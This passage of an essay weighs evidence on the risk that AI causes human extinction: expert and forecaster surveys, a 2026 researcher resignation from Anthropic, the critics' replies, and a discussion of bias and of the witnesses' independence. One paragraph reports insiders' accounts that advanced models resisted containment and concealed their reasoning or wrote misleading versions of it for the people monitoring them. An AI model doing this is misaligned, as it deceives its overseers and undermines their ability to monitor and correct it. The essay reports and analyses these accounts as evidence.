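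People who take part because the subject interests them give much higher figures. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and their median was about 50%. In a survey of people who had volunteered forecasts of AI progress, three quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes these forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

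People who study the risk may be right to be more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts know little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who know least are also the least concerned. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who learn them, or equally that worried people are more likely to learn them. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right. Similarly, most biblical scholars probably know more theology than atheists do, but that doesn't prove that God exists.

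More recent surveys suggest greater worry, but they don't measure the same thing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, but a person could want that because of cyberattacks or unemployment rather than extinction. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security leaders by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 61% put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Few of these leaders are likely to have learned their views on LessWrong, but a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction.

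Agreement among estimates can be weak evidence when they share a source. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10%, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. Developers train these models on much of the same text, so their agreement mostly reflects what people have already written.

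Surveys suggest that many AI researchers outside the movement put the probability of extinction above zero, but their typical estimate in 2023 was about a twentieth of Yudkowsky's. The 2023 survey is now three years old, and AI has since advanced much faster than most of the field expected.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives chose milder words for the press.

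According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

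His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who had compared forecasts with Yudkowsky in 2021, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

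Critics soon offered explanations for this fear. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, blames films about murderous robots, which make such a future feel likely, and social bubbles in which frightened people mostly hear from one another. He also thinks alarmists become dependent on the attention they get. AI companies, he argues, welcome the fear as advertising, because a machine that could wipe out humanity must be powerful, and that attracts investors. Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, called the affair a psy-op.

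Some of these explanations fit Coxon better than others. The films are a weak explanation, since hundreds of millions of people have seen them without quitting their jobs. He gained his huge audience after he resigned, so it can't have caused his fear, although it could help sustain it. Advertising fits worst. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan 2026), an essay hostile to the rationalists, reports that Coxon left two months before his shares in the company vested and gave them up. Someone trying to advertise a former employer would be unlikely to give up that much money. The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right, since Dorothy Martin's followers were also sincere and were wrong. The social bubble is the most serious of Hamiel's suggestions.

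Besides speculating about motives, Hamiel argues that nobody has evidence of an AI rapidly improving itself, and that people who predict extinction never explain in detail how it would happen. He cites a report in which the research organisation RAND could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but could not rule it out. These arguments would need an answer even if Coxon's fear came entirely from films. The first is weaker than it once was. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the American government to help develop ways of controlling its pace.

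In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. The most advanced ones sometimes concealed their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

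### How independent the witnesses are

Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for Prospect, complains that journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger hardly asked where their claims came from and assumed that people who build the technology must know best. Ball notes that Nick Bostrom published much the same warning in 2014. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that the men now seem to believe it.

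Other critics describe how the idea could have reached the companies. Duncan traces the loudest warnings to a single scene linked by friendships, love affairs and funding, and says that its former members work at AI companies, safety institutes and grant-makers. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, notes that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Sam Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, describes Anthropic as essentially an effective altruist organisation. Hubinger himself once worked at MIRI.

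Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, argues that the movement's leaders and funders promoted existential risk as part of a strategy to make transhumanism respectable. An article in Fast Company Middle East likewise says the story of annihilation was "engineered". But true ideas also spread through networks and money. Doctors learned about germs from teachers, friends and foundations, and some funders of the research wanted prestige. To debunk the fear of AI, Gleiberman would have to show that the people who adopted it would have done so whatever the evidence.

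The network's history does show that critics are right to distrust a headcount. Suppose three researchers each have the record of the detached group, so that each is four times as likely to believe a true warning as a false one. If they reached their views independently, their agreement would raise a 10% estimate to about 88%. If two of them took their view from the third, their agreement would raise it to only 31%, the same as one researcher alone. Coxon, Hubinger, Nanda and Christiano fall between these cases, and some of them are probably closer to the second. People who already feared AI have often joined AI companies hoping to make it safe, so the opinions of Anthropic's safety staff partly reflect who applies to work there.

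Hubinger and Christiano have the closest known ties to the movement's debates. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so he is a slightly more independent witness than a safety researcher, though he worked for years among people who discussed the danger. Geoffrey Hinton is more independent than Coxon. According to Ball, Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The national security leaders probably have the fewest ties, but they know the least about how the systems work.

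Employees see unreleased models, which gives them evidence they could not get from a shared reading list. If a model hides its reasoning in a test that could have turned out otherwise, an employee who first learned to fear AI from the Sequences can still report it accurately. But people who expect deception may read it into ambiguous behaviour, so results that hostile outsiders can repeat are stronger evidence than anonymous accounts of them. Even accurate accounts would show that present safeguards are failing, which is not enough to show that everyone will die.

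### The comfort and profit in denial

People who dismiss the danger can have motives too. Someone who believes AI will be harmless can save for retirement and raise children without dread, and doesn't have to do anything about AI. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the effective altruists' forum, uses such motives to explain why readers reject an argument that AI will inevitably cause extinction. A. Nobody says that they find the idea overwhelming and that experts who reject it are protecting their professional pride. The post lists objections such as "There are too many unknowns" and calls them all psychological defence mechanisms. This is Bulverism in defence of a belief in doom, because "too many unknowns" is an excellent objection to a claim of inevitability, and calling it a defence mechanism doesn't answer it.

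People can also benefit from denying the danger of AI. A company that holds back a model loses ground to its rivals, and its investors lose money. Governments have reasons to play the danger down too. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Trump administration sees slowing AI development as a threat in itself, because it expects China to carry on. An official who has ruled out a pause has a reason to hope the country doesn't need one.

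Hamiel is right that alarm can be profitable as well, and safety researchers who depend on grants have an interest in the danger being real. But companies do not profit from every warning. A vague danger in the distant future makes the product sound impressive, while a specific danger in the next model is expensive because it gives people a reason to stop the company from selling it. The staff who spoke to Axios feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and they described the specific kind of danger.

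The same arithmetic applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. Suppose a group of investors would dismiss a warning 90% of the time if it were false and 80% of the time if it were true. If someone thought the warning had a 10% chance of being true, the investors' dismissal should lower that estimate only to about 9%. A rationalist who ignores them makes only a small mistake, as long as the rationalist discounts the testimony of worried friends in the same way.

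The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted predictions of AI doom since at least 2018, when he published a long defence of human progress. In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, says he declined because competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. A believer could say that Pinker is too attached to the idea of progress to accept that it might end in disaster, while a sceptic could say the same of Alexander's attachment to predicting disaster, since he helped write *AI 2027*. Both might be true, but each man has published his reasons at length, and readers who can follow them can judge them without relying on either man's authority.
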